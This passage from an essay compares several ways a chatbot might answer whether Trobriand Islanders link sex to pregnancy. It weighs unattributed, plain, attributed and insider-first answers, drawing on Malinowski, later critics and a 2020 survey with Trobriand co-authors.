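> Very probably not. Most Trobriand Islanders today have probably learned at school or a clinic that sex causes pregnancy, though many may also think that spirits play a part. A century ago, most probably thought that a spirit child had to enter the woman, and that sex only prepared the way. It is unclear how many knew that semen was necessary.

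An attributed answer takes more room:

The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who worked in the Trobriand Islands between 1915 and 1918, reported that islanders attributed pregnancy to ancestral spirits and thought that sex only opened the way. Alex Rentoul, a colonial magistrate, disputed his account in 1931. In 1966 Edmund Leach argued that such statements expressed religious doctrine rather than ignorance. In 1968 Melford Spiro replied that scholars should take them literally. Annette Weiner, who began work there in 1971, was told that spirit children cause conception but that husbands help the child to grow. In 2020 Sergio Jarillo and colleagues, five of them Trobrianders, found that most of 92 islanders denied that the dead are reborn.

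An insider-first answer leads with Trobriand accounts:

> Trobriand authors have written little about this directly. Ignatius Ketobwau, a theologian from Kiriwina, explained in 1997 that a person's fathers include the mother's husband, her sisters' husbands and members of the father's clan. In 2020 five researchers from Yalumgwa village and three foreign colleagues reported that most islanders they asked denied that the dead are reborn. The team also described how both parents shape a growing child. None of this settles whether islanders think conception needs a man. Bronislaw Malinowski, a foreign anthropologist, claimed that they do not think so, and other foreigners have disputed his claim since 1931.

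| Answer | Words | What it gets right | What it leaves out | What a Trobriand reader could object to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattributed | 28 | Many islanders have connected pregnancy with spirits | The source, the date and every disagreement | Most islanders in the 2020 survey rejected this account of rebirth |
| Plain | 61 | It separates the present from a century ago | How much of the older evidence comes from one man | It marks her great-grandparents on their biology |
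| Attributed | 105 | Who claimed what, and when | Whose evidence is better | It names six foreigners and no Trobrianders |
| Insider-first | 99 | How little Trobriand authors have written on the question | A direct answer | One theologian and one village can't speak for all the islands |

Every line of the unattributed answer, which is also the easiest to remember, is flawed. "Yes" presents a disputed 1916 report as what islanders think now. The next sentence is stronger than Malinowski's evidence supported. The last attributes to everyone a belief that 90 per cent of the people surveyed rejected, at least as it applies to people who died as adults.

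The plain answer is the most useful to someone in a hurry, but its opening is an inference. Islanders have had schools and clinics for decades, so most have very probably learned the biology, but nobody seems to have surveyed them about it. Leach would have objected to the answer's last sentence, which estimates how many "knew" about semen, because he thought social anthropology should not concern itself with what people privately believed. A person can also learn biology at school and still say that a spirit brought the baby, as Christians do when they call a child a gift from God. The answer allows for this in its second sentence but not when it discusses the past.

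Each sentence in the attributed answer is accurate, but a user may still come away with the wrong idea. The six people it names all seem to be witnesses, but Leach and Spiro had never worked in the Trobriands and were arguing over other people's reports, including Malinowski's. The ordinary way of citing an article also names only a researcher at the University of Melbourne, not the five co-authors from Yalumgwa. A model could easily correct that by naming one of the five, such as Nagia Toyagena or Kenneth Kalubaku.

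The insider-first answer reveals a gap that the other answers conceal, but fills it with material on related subjects. Its passage from Ketobwau is about whom people call father, which isn't what the user asked. Its choice of insiders is also open to dispute. The paramount chief could fairly ask why a model should lead with researchers from Yalumgwa when he had vouched for a different account. They could reply that they surveyed people from dozens of villages, and that several members of his own lineage disagreed with that account. The chief seems to have helped both teams, since Jarillo and colleagues thank him as well. Ketobwau's own position is unclear too. In his 1997 article he implies that spirits admitted to Tuma can be reborn, but in the thesis it came from, as Jarillo and colleagues quote it, he says they live there eternally.

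### Putting the answers together

Much of this fits into one answer, again an illustration:

> This is very probably not true today, although nobody seems to have surveyed islanders about it. The claim comes from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who reported in 1916 that islanders traced pregnancy to the rebirth of ancestral spirits. Even he thought they gave sex some role, though a minor one. In 2020 a team that included five Trobriand researchers found that most islanders they asked denied that the dead are reborn, and that women denied it more often than men.

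This answer is 75 words, only a little longer than the plain answer. It gives the same verdict but also makes clear how thin the evidence is. It includes Malinowski's name and date because everything else depends on his account, while Rentoul, Leach and Spiro can be left out until the user asks. A Trobriand reader can see which claim to dispute and learns that other Trobrianders have already disputed part of it.

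Defenders of insider-first answers would still object that a foreigner's claim comes before the Trobriand research. But the answer would be hard to follow in the reverse order, because the 2020 finding means little to a reader who doesn't know that islanders were said to believe in rebirth. The user's question is a version of Malinowski's claim. If the user had asked what happens to Trobrianders after death, the survey could have come first.

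The views conflict more sharply over the opening words, "Very probably not", which are the model's own judgement and not the claim of any published author. A strict rule that every claim must be attributed to a named author would forbid them, and the user would have to work out the answer from sources that don't address the present. The plain view has the better case here, provided that the model admits it is making an inference. Attribution is safer for the older period, because a probability for what "most" islanders thought in 1915 would rest heavily on interviews in which some people were afraid to disagree.

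### If the user wants one sentence

A user who asks for a single sentence forces a choice among the parts that the longer answer could combine. One possibility is:

> Very probably not today, although the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski reported in 1916 that they credited pregnancy to ancestral spirits.

This keeps the verdict, the name and the date in 19 words. It leaves out the survey, the admission that nobody has asked islanders directly, and every Trobriand author. A longer sentence could include the 2020 finding, but it would also need an explanation of how rebirth relates to fathers.

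A strictly insider-first sentence would be worse. "Trobriand authors have written very little about this" is true but doesn't answer the user's question, and a sentence based on Ketobwau's list of fathers would answer a different one. A strict attributor could write that Malinowski said so and Rentoul disagreed, which is accurate about 1931 but doesn't help a user who wants to know about the present. The chatbot could link to the 2020 article under its sentence so that curious users can read the Trobriand co-authors, though most users probably won't open it.
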